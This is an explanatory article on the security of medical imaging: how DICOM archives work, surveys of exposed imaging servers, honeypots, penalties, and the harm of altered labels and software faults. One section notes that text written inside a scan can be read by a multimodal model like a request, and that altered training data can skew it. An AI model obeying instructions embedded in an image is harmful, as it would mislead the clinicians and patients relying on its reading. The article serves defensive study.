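# Tampering with medical imaging: hospital archives, DICOM files and the AI models that read scans

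## How a scan travels from the scanner to its reader

Medical image tampering is the unauthorised alteration of a scan, its accompanying data, or a computer program's reading of it. Doctors use X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to look for tumours, bleeding and fractures, and they sometimes treat a patient based on the images alone. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), a study of forged lung scans, reports that scanners in the United States produced roughly 79 million CT and 38 million MRI scans in 2016. Hospitals keep scans as computer files in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the servers that receive, store and distribute them. Nearly every hospital has one, according to *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards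 and Technology.

The files and the network messages that carry them follow DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the international standard for medical images. The security researchers Huq and Alves point out in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* that its designers worked when hospital networks had no link to the internet. Hospitals have since added cloud archives, remote access for radiologists who read scans at home and, more recently, AI models that answer questions about a scan.

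Exposure means that strangers can reach a server, theft means that somebody has copied scans from it, and alteration means that a scan no longer shows what the scanner recorded. Proving one does not prove another, and the defences differ. Mirsky and colleagues observe that security policy in health care has mostly dealt with privacy, and much less with whether the data are still correct.

### From the order to the picture

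In the workflow described in Cawthra and colleagues' guide, a chest CT begins when staff register the patient in the hospital information system. The doctor then enters an order, and a clinician schedules the scan in the radiology information system. These systems exchange messages in HL7, a standard for clinical records that is separate from DICOM. The patient's name and order number therefore come from the hospital's administrative systems, before the scan starts. The technologist then picks the patient from a worklist. Picking the wrong line is common enough that the guide lists correcting it among an archive's routine jobs.

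During the scan, an X-ray tube circles the chest while detectors on the far side record how much radiation gets through at each angle. Reconstruction software on the scanner's own computer calculates image slices from these raw measurements. It can use the same data to produce a set of thin slices for fine detail and a set of thick ones for quick reading. The scanner reports what it did in a separate record. Under *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026), a part of the DICOM standard published by the American trade association NEMA, nobody can modify that record once the scanner has completed it, so a technologist who reconstructs more slices later must open a new one. The record lists the images the scanner created whether or not anyone stored them, so it can't be used to confirm what is in the archive.

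Up to this point the technologist and the manufacturer's software control the data. Raw measurements seldom leave the scanner, and hospitals rarely keep them for long, so the reconstructed slices are usually the earliest version anyone can consult later. The technologist reviews the slices, may add annotations, and sends them to the PACS.

### What a DICOM file holds

The scanner saves the slices as DICOM files. Each file contains pixel data, which is the picture, and metadata, which is a set of labelled fields. The fields give the patient's name, date of birth and record number, the referring physician, the time of the scan, the device's serial number and technical settings such as pixel size in millimetres. The standard defines more than 4,500 possible fields, and manufacturers may add private ones, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a review of the security literature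 by Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020). The picture still typically makes up more than 99 per cent of the file.

DICOM arranges files in four levels. A patient has one or more studies, a study contains series, and a series contains images. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.1 2024c* (2024), for a scanner, a study corresponds roughly to one ordered procedure and a series to one part of the scanning protocol. The coughing patient's chest CT is therefore one study, with the thin slices as one series and the thick slices as another. Every study, series and image has a unique identifier, which archives use in searches.

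An image file also carries details of the levels above it: the patient, study, series and equipment. The patient's name therefore appears in every slice of the scan, and it is also stored in the archive's database and the radiology information system. This duplication can help a checker detect tampering, because a name altered in one place will no longer match the others.

The images offer no such cross-check. A CT scan can contain more than 157 million pixels, according to Mirsky and colleagues, equivalent to 600 slices of 512 by 512 pixels. No radiologist could tell from memory that a few thousand of them had changed since the day before. Unless someone has digitally signed the file, nothing in it ties the image to its labels or shows that either is unchanged since the scanner produced it.

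### The handshake and the commands

Before the scanner can send commands to the archive, it must open a connection, which DICOM calls an association. The scanner's request gives its own name, the name of the system it is calling, and the kinds of data it proposes to exchange. The archive then accepts or rejects the request. A rejection can include a reason, such as an unrecognised caller name.

The names are short labels, known as application entity titles, which network administrators assign so that each system on a network has its own. Under NEMA's *DICOM PS3.8 2026c* (2026), the receiving system is responsible for verifying the caller's name. The receiver checks only whether the name is on its list, and a machine can put any name in its request. The names also cross the network in readable form, so Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, class them as a means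 of routing and compatibility that provides minimal security. Some archives do not consult a list at all. According to *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, a white paper from the professional societies HIMSS and SIIM, administrators may configure a receiver to be "promiscuous", meaning that it accepts objects and requests from any source.

Until 2004, DICOM gave a workstation no way to tell the archive which user was making a request, Eichelberg and colleagues note. The present standard lets the calling system send a username, a username with a passcode, or one of several kinds of token from a login service, but this step is optional. Under NEMA's *DICOM PS3.7 2026a* (2026), a receiving system that does not support user identification still accepts the association (the DICOM connection) but leaves out the confirmation, and the caller can then decide whether to continue. This rule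 lets a caller avoid an archive that does not support user identification, but it does not protect an archive that does not require identification. Hospitals did not often use the feature, according to *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*.

After the handshake, five commands do most of the work. Their definitions are in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.7 2024c* (2024):

- C-ECHO tests whether the connection works.
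- C-FIND searches the archive and returns a list of matches.
- C-GET fetches images over the same association.
- C-MOVE tells the archive to send images to a named system, which may be a third party.
- C-STORE sends an image to another system for storage.

Sources disagree about how a C-MOVE request specifies where to send scans, which matters for theft. Yaben and colleagues describe the destination as an arbitrary network address that the requester supplies. In NEMA's *DICOM PS3.8 2026c*, it is an application entity title, a name that the archive must match to an address before it can send anything. An archive with a short, well-kept list of names is therefore harder to misuse for theft than Yaben and colleagues' description suggests.

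None of the five commands can edit an image already in the archive. C-STORE can add a false image as a new file, but changing the pixels of an existing file requires access to the archive's software or disks, or to the scan while it is in transit. The standard does not require archives to treat the five commands differently, and Yaben and colleagues find that most products ask for no further proof of identity after the handshake. A system allowed to test the connection can therefore usually also search, fetch and store.

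This is partly by design, because DICOM supplies mechanisms and leaves policy to the hospital. Under NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), each system is supposed to have secured its own surroundings before it communicates with any other, and two systems that agree to an association accept some level of trust in each other. That division of responsibility is defensible on a closed network with a diligent administrator, but it fails where the network is not closed. Yaben and colleagues counted 3,979 DICOM services that accept unauthenticated connections from the open internet. The older literature encouraged this trust, with many publications on image sharing implying that the network inside the hospital is safe and that protection need begin only at its edge. Eichelberg and colleagues think that view may have been sensible twenty years earlier but no longer is.

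### Storage, display and report

The archive writes the files to disk and keeps a searchable database of their metadata. The PACS administrators now share control of the files with other people. Equipment vendors log in remotely to maintain the system, a cloud company may hold the disks, and a large hospital may run several archives connected to a shared one.

Some of these people change stored scans for good reasons. They reject poor-quality images, move scans that the technologist filed under the wrong patient, and delete scans whose retention period has run out. An alarm triggered by every change would therefore produce frequent false alarms. To tell tampering from routine maintenance, a hospital needs to know who made each change and on what authority.

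When the radiologist opens the study, the workstation, which may be in the hospital or in a teleradiology company's office in another city, retrieves the slices from the archive. CT pixels record density on the Hounsfield scale, where water is 0 and air is −1,000. A screen cannot usefully show the whole range at once, so the viewer maps a chosen band of values, called the window, to shades of grey. A window suited to lung tissue shows the organs in the middle of the chest as a white mass, and one suited to those organs shows the lungs as black. The radiologist controls the viewer's settings, so the image on screen depends on those settings as well as on the pixels.

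The radiologist's notes go back to the PACS for the report, and the doctor who ordered the scan often acts on the report without opening the images. A change made between the scan and the reading therefore misleads both the radiologist and the treating doctor. Mirsky and colleagues set out to test this weakness. Cawthra and colleagues rated the risk of a misdiagnosis from altered images as high. They rated the likelihood that someone would alter the data, in transit or in storage, as only moderate, and the likelihood of stolen credentials and stolen data as high. These ratings are a project team's judgements about a laboratory copy of a hospital network, not measured rates.

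### Secrecy and integrity

Confidentiality concerns who can see data, and integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authority. One can easily fail without the other. For example, a thief who copies an archive leaves every scan in it correct, and a forger can alter one scan without reading anybody else's.

The basic tool for checking integrity is the hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If a single pixel changes, so does the hash, so comparing an old hash with a fresh one reveals the change unless the forger can also replace the old hash. A digital signature addresses this weakness by combining the hash with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one for an altered file without the secret key. A certificate identifies the public key's owner. It is a small file that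 contains the key, the name of its owner (a person or a machine) and an expiry date, and it carries the signature of a certification authority that has checked the owner's identity.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects secure websites, uses certificates to let two machines prove their identities. It then encrypts what they send, so that an eavesdropper cannot read it and a machine in the middle cannot alter it unnoticed. DICOM has offered TLS since 2000, but the archive decrypts the scan on arrival, and TLS does not protect the file after that. A digital signature stays with the file through every later copy, but it does not hide the contents or show that the image was accurate when it was signed. Disk encryption protects scans if someone steals the disks, but does little against someone who has logged in with permission to make changes.

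Encryption and digital signatures are optional in DICOM, and in 2020 very few scanners supported either. Eichelberg and colleagues attribute this to a chicken-and-egg problem in which hospitals see little point in demanding the features while most of their other devices lack them, and manufacturers see little point in building them without that demand. A hospital can add encryption to an old scanner by putting a gateway in front of it. Signatures require more changes because the devices that read the images have to check them.

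### The branch to an AI model

Software has read scans alongside radiologists for many years. Computer-aided detection tools, each built for a single task, take a study from the archive and mark suspicious spots. Multimodal models are newer. They take images and text and answer in text, so a doctor can give one a slice from the chest CT and ask whether it shows a nodule.

An AI model prompted with images and text usually doesn't receive the DICOM file itself. Software from the hospital or a supplier selects the slices, applies a window and converts the result into an ordinary image with 256 shades of grey. The model receives metadata only if that software copies them into the prompt as text. Whoever runs the conversion controls what the model receives, and a signature on the original file doesn't verify the converted copy.

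The model then converts the picture into a form it can process alongside text. It handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. For an image, the software first resizes or crops the picture and cuts it into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A part of the model called the vision encoder converts the squares into lists of numbers, and a further layer adjusts these to the format of the text tokens, sometimes merging neighbouring squares. The image tokens and the tokens of the doctor's question form one sequence, from which the model computes its answer one token at a time. Markers may show where the image begins and ends, but the model can still read any writing in the picture much as it reads the question, and only its training inclines it to treat the writing as evidence and the question as a request.

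Developers train these models on large collections of scans and reports, and some systems look up documents while they answer. Someone who alters that material can also distort how a model reads an unaltered scan.

| Place | What could change there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A scan on its way between two machines | Hospital network staff; outside carriers for remote reading |
| Archive | Stored scans, their database entries, or whether a scan is there at all | PACS administrators, vendor support staff, cloud host |
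| Metadata | Name, time, pixel size and other fields | Registration staff and the scanner at first, archive staff later |
| File | The container around picture and labels, including parts that viewers do not display | Any system that writes or converts the file |
| Pixels | The picture itself | Scanner software at first, then anyone with permission to overwrite the file |
| Model input | The choice of slices, the converted picture, the prompt | The hospital or the AI supplier |
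| Training set | Example scans, their labels, reference documents | The model's developer and its data suppliers |

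## Imaging servers open to the internet

An archive open to the internet responds to a stranger's connection request the same way it responds to one from the hospital's own scanners. Several teams have counted such servers, and Yaben and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark did the most to exclude fakes. In January 2026 they scanned the whole IPv4 range three times, covering the older and still dominant set of about four billion internet addresses. A single pass would have missed machines, because many DICOM viewers run on ordinary office computers that are not always on.

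In each sweep, a fast scanner first probed the five ports (numbered channels on which a machine listens) that DICOM software commonly uses. About 3.1 million addresses replied, but nearly all of them were running other software. A second program then attempted the DICOM handshake with each address that replied. If the server accepted, the program sent a C-ECHO, the DICOM connection test, and stopped. It offered no username or password, gave the university's name as the caller, and asked for no patient data.

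The team found 6,646 addresses that appeared to run DICOM and discarded 2,625 of them, or 39 per cent, as decoys or noise. Of the 4,021 that remained, 3,979 accepted the handshake and answered the connection test, all without encryption, and 42 refused the handshake.

The handshake usually shows which software a server runs. Based on this, 1,782 of the 3,979 servers ran outdated software, and 1,551 ran versions with publicly known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The team inferred the flaws from version numbers and did not test them.

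Much less is known about who owns these machines. The team could match only 256 of them to named archive products. Most run open-source DICOM toolkits, which manufacturers build into printers, imaging devices and custom servers. Address records led to just five hospitals and a number of clinics. Huq and Alves, who work for the security company TrendAI, identified 334 organisations, 231 of them health care providers, in a separate set of 3,627 servers.

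### Sorting servers from decoys

A honeypot is a fake server that researchers put online to see who attacks it. A network telescope is a block of otherwise unused addresses that records whatever traffic arrives. Either can look like a DICOM server in an internet scan, so a count that includes them overstates the number of clinics at risk.

Yaben and colleagues used five tests to remove honeypots (decoy servers), and two of the tests accounted for nearly all the removals. One dropped 1,419 addresses that responded to DICOM requests on more than three of the five ports scanned, including 1,103 that responded on all five. A real archive seldom needs more than one or two. Data from the scanning service Censys showed that the flagged addresses also offered an abnormal number of unrelated services. The other test dropped 1,194 addresses whose replies lacked a software identifier that the standard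 requires. Dicompot, the main open-source DICOM honeypot, omits this identifier, while every viewer the team tested included it. The remaining tests caught a few dozen servers that echoed the caller's values, sent the wrong type of message or carried an identifier built into an old version of Dicompot.

The identifier test is the less reliable of the two, and Yaben and colleagues acknowledge that the omission may not be unique to Dicompot. Huq and Alves found 1,175 servers with the same omission but kept them in their total because they might be custom or proprietary systems. Yaben and colleagues' count would rise by 30 per cent if all 1,194 of the addresses they dropped were real and accepted connections. Huq and Alves's count would fall from 3,627 to about 2,450 if all 1,175 servers were decoys.

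The filter may also have removed some servers that refuse unknown callers. Under the DICOM standard, a refusal carries no software identifier, so a test that looks for one could misclassify a well-guarded server as a decoy. That might help explain why only 42 refusals remained after filtering, when a scan three months earlier found that about half of all DICOM services refused the caller. Such an error would not affect the figure of 3,979.

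Decoys can also be mistaken for real servers. *DICOMHawk* (Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues, 2026) describes a honeypot from the same Danish group that supplies a plausible software identifier and opens only two DICOM ports, so it should pass all five tests. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, labelled Dicompot a honeypot but DICOMHawk a medical device.

While notifying vendors, Yaben and colleagues also learned of 147 honeypots imitating OsiriX, a Mac program for viewing scans. They do not say whether their filter had caught these honeypots. Huq and Alves counted 526 OsiriX servers, 321 of them on the same 2009 release, and warned that one exploit could work against all of those. Honeypots made from one template would also share a release, so some of the 321 may have been decoys.

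In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) scanned for medical systems in October 2025 and then wrote to the operators. Only 26 people answered the questionnaire, and 13 of them volunteered that their system was a honeypot. People who run honeypots may be more likely to read such mail, so the true share of honeypots is probably well below half.

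### Why the counts do not form a trend

The first large survey of imaging servers open to the internet was Stites and Pianykh's *How Secure Is Your Radiology Department?* (2016), which found 2,774 DICOM systems, 719 of them completely unprotected. In 2019 the German company Greenbone examined 2,300 archives. Naked Security's *Researchers find 737 million medical images exposed on the internet* reports that 590 of them were accessible and held 24 million records. The security company CybelAngel then searched for six months and, according to ITPro's *Researchers find 45 million medical images exposed online*, found 45 million images that anyone could open without a password.

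Yazdanmehr reported 3,806 servers open to the internet in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (2023), a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference. Yazdanmehr's firm, Aplite, had scanned for more than six months from several locations. The most recent count, in Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026), covers only the United Kingdom and lists more than 30 systems that answered DICOM requests.

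| Source | When | Method | Treatment of decoys | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stites and Pianykh | Published 2016 | Own internet-wide scan | None | 2,774 systems, 719 fully open |
| Greenbone, in Naked Security | 2019 | Listings from Shodan and Censys, then access tests | Not stated | 2,300 archives examined, 590 accessible |
| CybelAngel, in ITPro | Published 2020 | Shodan and similar search engines | Not stated | 45 million images on about 2,140 servers |
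| Yazdanmehr | 2023 | Repeated scans over six months, with data retrieval | Removed, method unpublished | 3,806 servers |
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | One scan, then a search request | None | 9,141 services, 4,562 accepting a connection |
| Huq and Alves | November to December 2025 | Shodan listings, no direct contact | Shodan's honeypot score and response checks | 3,627 servers |
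| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | Three merged sweeps, connection test only | Five published tests | 3,979 addresses |
| Rapid7 | Published March 2026 | Own scanning system, UK only | Not stated | More than 30 systems |

The counts in the last column are not directly comparable, so the rise from 2,774 to 3,979 in ten years may not reflect growth. Brüggemann and colleagues count each port on each machine separately, while Yaben and colleagues count addresses. Merging three sweeps finds more machines than a single sweep, and may count a machine twice if its address changed in between. The teams also scanned different ports from different places, and some networks block known scanners.

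Counts of DICOM hosts in the United Kingdom depend heavily on the method. Brüggemann and colleagues found 133 in October 2025, Huq and Alves found 75 a month or two later, and Rapid7 published its figure of more than 30 in March 2026. Mass repairs are unlikely to explain the fall, because Brüggemann and colleagues repeated their worldwide scan some weeks after the first and found almost as many DICOM hosts.

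Later citations add to the confusion. Yazdanmehr's slides list 16.1 million records with personal details, such as names and birth dates, and 43.5 million with health information, for a total of "over 59M". A person with both kinds of record may be counted twice. Three later papers cite the talk for totals of 16 million, 43.5 million and 59 million respectively. Huq and Alves cite the CybelAngel figure as a 2024 result and as evidence of growing exposure, but the report dates from 2020.

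Health-ISAC's *Exposed to the Bare Bone* gives a larger figure, more than 1.2 million, but it covers health care devices and systems of every kind. For DICOM alone, each worldwide survey in the past three years has found several thousand reachable servers. These surveys show that the problem persists, but not whether it is getting worse.

### From an open connection to a readable record

Yaben and colleagues sort exposure into four levels. At the first, a server can be identified as using DICOM. At the second, it accepts a handshake without credentials. At the third, it carries out the connection test, and at the fourth, it gives access to patient data. For ethical reasons, they tested only up to the third level and presumed that servers that reached it would also give access to patient data.

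Their laboratory tests give the presumption some support. They installed four archive servers and two viewers from five vendors, put a dummy scan on each and ran their own probe against them. None required a username or password, and in every basic installation a caller who completed the handshake could use the full range of DICOM commands. But the team had turned off the computer's firewall, and the tests showed only what the products permit before a hospital configures them.

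Brüggemann and colleagues connected to the servers under an arbitrary name and sent a search request for a single patient record. They read only the status code in the reply, which showed whether the server would release a record, and did not store the record's contents. Of the 4,562 services that had accepted a connection, 1,780 (39 per cent) returned a record. These services ran on 1,129 machines.

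The figure also has weaknesses. The team did not filter out decoys, so a honeypot stocked with invented patients would pass the test, and they could not tell test data from real data. Still, Yazdanmehr's result is consistent with it. Only 1,159 of the 3,806 servers, or 30 per cent, offered search and retrieval, while the rest offered only storage. A printer or an image receiver can pass a connection test without holding an archive that anyone could search.

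Perhaps three or four in ten servers that accept a connection expose readable records. Yaben and colleagues cite the millions of records Yazdanmehr found to argue against the idea that exposed servers hold mostly test data, and they note that his count of 3,806 servers is close to their own 3,979. This shows that some exposed servers hold real data, but not that most of the 3,979 do.

The share of DICOM hosts that returned a record also varies widely by country, from 75 of 156 in Germany and 58 of 133 in the United Kingdom to 262 of 2,107 in the United States and 28 of 981 in Brazil. Many of the servers that rejected the Brüggemann team did so because it had addressed them by the wrong name, so the name was in effect a password, though a weak one. In 170 cases, a directory service on the same machine gave the name to anyone who asked. Yazdanmehr found 758 servers protected only by a product's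 default name or a common one. Just 128 of the 3,806 servers had what he considered strong authorisation, meaning a name nobody could guess or a list of permitted addresses.

No internet-wide study has measured the replacement of records, as distinct from reading them. Yazdanmehr demonstrated that an intruder can retrieve an existing series, make an additional image with the same identifiers, and store it, so that staff who open the series see the false image among the genuine ones. The method needs a server that permits both retrieval and storage. Yazdanmehr advises vendors to refuse new images in an existing series after a set time, such as an hour after the last one arrived.

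None of the teams tried to store a file on someone else's server, because the file could end up in a patient's record. The number of exposed archives that would accept a false image is therefore unknown. The 2,647 storage-only servers appear to leak nothing, but they are designed to accept files, and some may pass those files on to an archive.

Brüggemann and colleagues found a similar gap in HL7, the standard for clinical records. They located 917 HL7 services on the open internet, and only 14 showed any sign of checking who was sending data. Because HL7 exists mainly to write data, the team assumed that a stranger could alter records on almost all of them, but again did not test this. With FHIR, HL7's web-based successor, 242 services returned patient totals without a login. These added up to about 2.1 million patients, though some may be duplicates or test entries.

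### What happened after the warnings

In April 2026, Yaben and colleagues rechecked the servers they had found, before telling anyone about them. About half no longer responded. Fewer than 5 per cent of those later came back online, all with updated software. Among the servers that stayed online, 87 showed signs of an update, most of them after the disclosure of a new flaw in a widely used toolkit. Hundreds of servers with a comparable flaw from 2022 showed no signs of an update.

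The team then notified vendors and its regional computer emergency response team, which passed the warnings on to operators, and scanned again in May. Fewer than 5 per cent of the changes between April and May actually reduced exposure, and the team could not distinguish even those from ordinary turnover. Most vendors were resistant or sceptical, with some blaming their customers' configurations, and one filed the message as spam. The team estimated that up to half of the exposed services receive no maintenance.

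The disappearance of half the servers by April may overstate the progress, because the team revisited only known addresses. Many internet providers reassign addresses from time to time, so a server that has moved can look like one that has closed. Brüggemann and colleagues rescanned the whole internet four weeks after sending their own warnings, which covered 5,806 hosts, so they could count new hosts as well as missing ones. They found that 3,004 DICOM hosts had gone and 2,854 new ones had appeared, a net fall of 150, or 1.64 per cent. Of the 22 operators who told them whether they had changed anything, four had.

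### Who visits an exposed server

Yaben and colleagues also ran two copies of Dicompot for 324 days, from June 2025 to April 2026, one on the university's network and one on a commercial cloud service in Frankfurt. The raw logs contained 23,405 sessions, but Dicompot had recorded any attempt to open a network connection as a DICOM session, and much of the traffic on the university copy came from the university's own security scanner.

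The team kept only sessions in which the caller had stated its software version, as real DICOM programs do in practice, which left 4,998 sessions. The count fell by 83 per cent on the university copy, from 19,358 to 3,242, and by 57 per cent on the Frankfurt copy. The university copy's raw log had therefore shown about six times the real activity, and anyone who uses a honeypot's raw log to measure attacks on hospitals could be wrong by a similar factor.

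Most of the remaining activity was reconnaissance. Callers sent 212 connection tests and 15 searches, and none fetched an image. Each search asked for every record and received all 50 invented patient records. Yaben and colleagues class all 15 searches as deliberate attempts to extract data. Twelve came from a single academic institution whose website states that it conducts only non-malicious scans, so "attack" is a strong word for most of them. The team suspects that skilled intruders recognised the decoy and left before doing anything revealing. They may be right, but researchers and search engines that only count servers would leave the same trace.

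DICOMHawk offers a partial check, since its designers built it to be harder to recognise. It holds real, publicly released scans under invented names and has a web login page like those of commercial archives. Elzer and colleagues ran it beside Dicompot for 86 days. It drew 48 per cent more daily sessions in the cloud and 18 per cent more on the university network, but visitors sent it only nine commands, compared with eight for Dicompot.

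Over 424 days, from June 2025 to August 2026, the decoy server DICOMHawk logged 9,889 sessions and 93 commands. The commands included 66 connection tests and 26 searches. The searches came from six addresses, and one academic institution made 15 of them. One caller tried to fetch a study, and nobody tried to store a file. This means little for Dicompot, another decoy, which does not support storage, but DICOMHawk does, so an intruder could have planted an image there. The result is still weak evidence about hospitals, because none of the decoys was on a hospital network and a fault stopped DICOMHawk's logging for part of the period.

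The web login page drew far more traffic, with 76,614 failed login attempts, nearly all from automated programs looking for unrelated software. Elzer and colleagues judged 40 of the attempts to be medical because the usernames or passwords referred to hospital departments, nursing or imaging archives. They count these 40 as attacks, along with the searches and the fetch, for a total of 67. Some of the 40 may have come from hospital staff who had landed on the wrong page.

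Brüggemann and colleagues ran their own decoy for nine months from November 2024 and recorded a higher rate of searching. About 12 per cent of its 3,425 requests, or roughly 420, were searches, compared with 15 and 26 searches in the Danish studies. The reason for the difference is unclear, though Shodan and Censys were among the visitors.

### Penalties for exposed archives

Regulators have penalised a few operators. In April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the health privacy law HIPAA, announced that Northeast Radiology had paid $350,000 over a breach of its PACS server (HHS, 2025). Unauthorised people had accessed images on the server between April 2019 and January 2020, and the company, which runs imaging centres in New York and Connecticut, notified 298,532 patients. Investigators found that it had never properly assessed the risks to its data,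 and it agreed to two years of monitoring.

A month later HHS (2025) settled with Vision Upright MRI, a small Californian provider, for $5,000. The company had kept the images of 21,778 people on an unsecured server, had never done a risk analysis, and had missed the 60-day deadline for telling patients about the breach. According to HIPAA Journal, it is unclear whether the outsider who accessed the server was a hacker, a security researcher or someone else.

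In December 2020 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined two doctors in private practice €3,000 and €6,000. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the CNIL had found thousands of scans freely accessible on the doctors' servers during an online check in September 2019. The newspaper reports that one server had exposed 2,200 images for about five years and the other more than 5,300 series for four months, with patients' names and dates of birth visible. The CNIL faulted both doctors for poor security and for failing to report the breach. One of them, an orthopaedic surgeon, told the CNIL the day after it contacted him that he had closed the access, according to a 2022 ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

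All four penalties were for weak protection or late notice, and none depended on whether the scans were still correct. An operator without access logs would struggle to check this. HHS required Northeast Radiology to start reviewing its logs regularly.

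## False information in the data that accompany an image

A scan can mislead its reader even when its pixels are unaltered, because the reader also relies on the metadata. In *Medical Image Integrity Issues* (2024), David Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, uses that word for both the fields inside the file and the clinical data, free text and annotations that go with a scan. Researchers have deliberately changed this information in tests, but the documented errors in hospital software, which are accidents, give a better idea of the harm that a wrong label can do.

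### Decisions that rest on the labels

The name and record number attached to a scan determine whose record it enters. If somebody swaps two patients' labels, one of them may have surgery for the other's tumour, while the patient with the tumour gets a clean report.

Radiologists may also depend on metadata to tell left from right. In a chest CT they can use the position of the heart, but a head CT is nearly symmetrical. The small L and R at the edges of the picture come from fields that record how the patient lay in the scanner. On an ordinary X-ray the technologist usually places a lead letter beside the limb, so a reader can compare the letter in the picture with the side and body part in the file.

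Dates matter most when a doctor compares two scans. A nodule that grows by 2 mm in three months is much more alarming than one that takes three years to grow that much.

Multiplying a count of pixels by the pixel size gives a length in millimetres. A lung nodule 12 pixels wide measures 8.4 mm at 0.7 mm per pixel and 9.6 mm at 0.8 mm. If the file gives 0.8 mm when the true pixel size is 0.7 mm, and the slice spacing is right, the calculated volume is 31 per cent too large. Lung screening programmes commonly count a 25 per cent rise in volume as growth, so this error alone could lead to further tests for someone with a stable nodule.

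A CT file also stores its grey values as whole numbers, which two metadata fields, a multiplier and an offset, convert into Hounsfield units. Fat lies about 100 units below water, so an offset that is 100 too low makes fluid measure like fat. The file may also suggest a display window, which a radiologist can change if it looks wrong. A wrong offset is harder to notice because it shifts every value by the same amount and may make the picture only slightly too dark.

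Positron emission tomography (PET) probably depends on metadata more than any other common scan. A technologist injects a weakly radioactive tracer, often a sugar labelled with fluorine-18, which collects in many tumours. The file records the tracer, the injection time and the times at which the scan started and ended, according to *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard*. Software uses these fields, with the dose and the patient's weight, to calculate the standardised uptake value (SUV):

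SUV = tracer concentration in the tissue ÷ (dose remaining at scan time ÷ body weight)

An SUV of 1 means that the tissue holds as much tracer as it would if the tracer had spread evenly through the body. The software calculates the remaining dose from the injected dose, the elapsed time and the tracer's half-life, which is about 110 minutes for fluorine-18. An error in any of these recorded values therefore makes the SUV wrong.

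### What researchers have altered

The oldest of these experiments used compact discs, which small clinics relied on to exchange scans. *Security of Patient and Study Data Associated with DICOM Images* (2009) describes attempts to change patient and study details on the discs. The experimenters edited only the data files and left the viewing program unchanged. The altered discs worked like the originals, and only a detailed analysis of the file structure revealed the changes. The experimenters advised against trusting a disc when somebody stood to gain from altering it and the recipient could not compare it with the original.

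In 2018 researchers at the security company McAfee loaded a vulnerable PACS server with an invented patient and an X-ray of a knee, broke in, and downloaded the image. They then changed every "knee" in the metadata to "elbow" and uploaded the result. The server didn't check the change and kept the new labels. McAfee concluded that an intruder can permanently alter data and pictures, but this test altered only text. It also didn't show that the change would fool anyone, since any radiologist would have seen a knee.

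The false image that Yazdanmehr inserted into an existing series also depended on metadata, because the archive files images by their identifiers and does not compare the pictures. Yazdanmehr's slides label this attack "Demo" but do not name the product or the source of the data. They also describe a scenario in which an intruder destroys a series or adds false signs of illness, but they report no test with doctors.

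HL7 messages can also be altered. Brüggemann and colleagues describe a 2018 demonstration in which Dameff and colleagues placed their own tool between two systems and could read and change the messages passing between them.

The reviews offer explanation and advice but no new experiments in tampering with labels. Eichelberg and colleagues survey the published defences. *DICOM images have been hacked! Now what?*, by Desjardins, Mirsky and colleagues, explains the weaknesses of DICOM images to radiologists. In a 2020 interview, Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, Benoit Desjardins, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former hacker, described how an intruder could walk into a hospital, plug a laptop into a network socket in a hallway and reach the image servers.

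Desjardins also thinks radiologists are good at noticing when a scan is filed under the wrong patient's name. If a man's chest X-ray is normal and the next one under his name shows breasts, the radiologist will suspect a mislabelled scan. Few false labels are so obvious, since a false injection time or pixel size leaves nothing odd in the picture, and Desjardins recommends software that checks whether the parts of a file agree.

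None of these works reports a malicious change to the labels of a real patient's scan. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (2023) found no real attack of the kind Mirsky and colleagues had demonstrated on the images themselves. This is only slightly reassuring, because so few scanners digitally sign their images that a careful forgery could have gone unnoticed.

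### Wrong numbers from ordinary software faults

Software can also produce a false value from correct metadata. On 5 February 2025 the Canadian company Intelerad wrote to customers about a fault in its archive, IntelePACS. *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025), a notice from the US medical device regulator, FDA, reports that some versions calculated SUVs wrongly, but only for PET/CT studies acquired on days when clocks change for daylight saving. An incorrect SUV may lead to an incorrect diagnosis, according to the notice.

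The notice does not give the size of the error. Its instructions tell users to check the elapsed time, and a clock change suggests a mistake of one hour, so the effect of such a mistake is worth working out. Suppose a technologist injects 370 megabecquerels (MBq, a unit of radioactivity) of a fluorine-18 tracer and the scan starts an hour later:

- With the correct elapsed time of 60 minutes, the remaining dose is 370 × 2^(−60/110), or about 253 MBq.
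- With a false elapsed time of 120 minutes, it is 370 × 2^(−120/110), or about 174 MBq.

Fluorine-18, a tracer used in PET scans, has a half-life of 110 minutes. If software wrongly adds an hour to the time between injection and scan, it underestimates the remaining dose by a factor of 2^(60/110), or about 1.46. The standardised uptake value (SUV) is calculated by dividing by that dose, so a lesion with a true SUV of 2.5 would show as 3.65. If the software subtracted an hour instead, the lesion would show as 1.71, a fall of 32 per cent. Cancer specialists often take a fall of 30 per cent between two scans as a sign that treatment is working, so this error could make a useless drug look effective.

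The fault probably affected few patients, because clocks change on Sundays, when few hospitals run routine PET scans, and the recall covers 88 installations. Still, Intelerad asked customers to review scans from clock-change days as far back as 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for about three years. American clocks went forward on 9 March 2025, and the company expected to have corrected software by the end of that month. Until the new version arrived, users had to adjust the injection and series times in IntelePACS by hand, check the elapsed time and recalculate.

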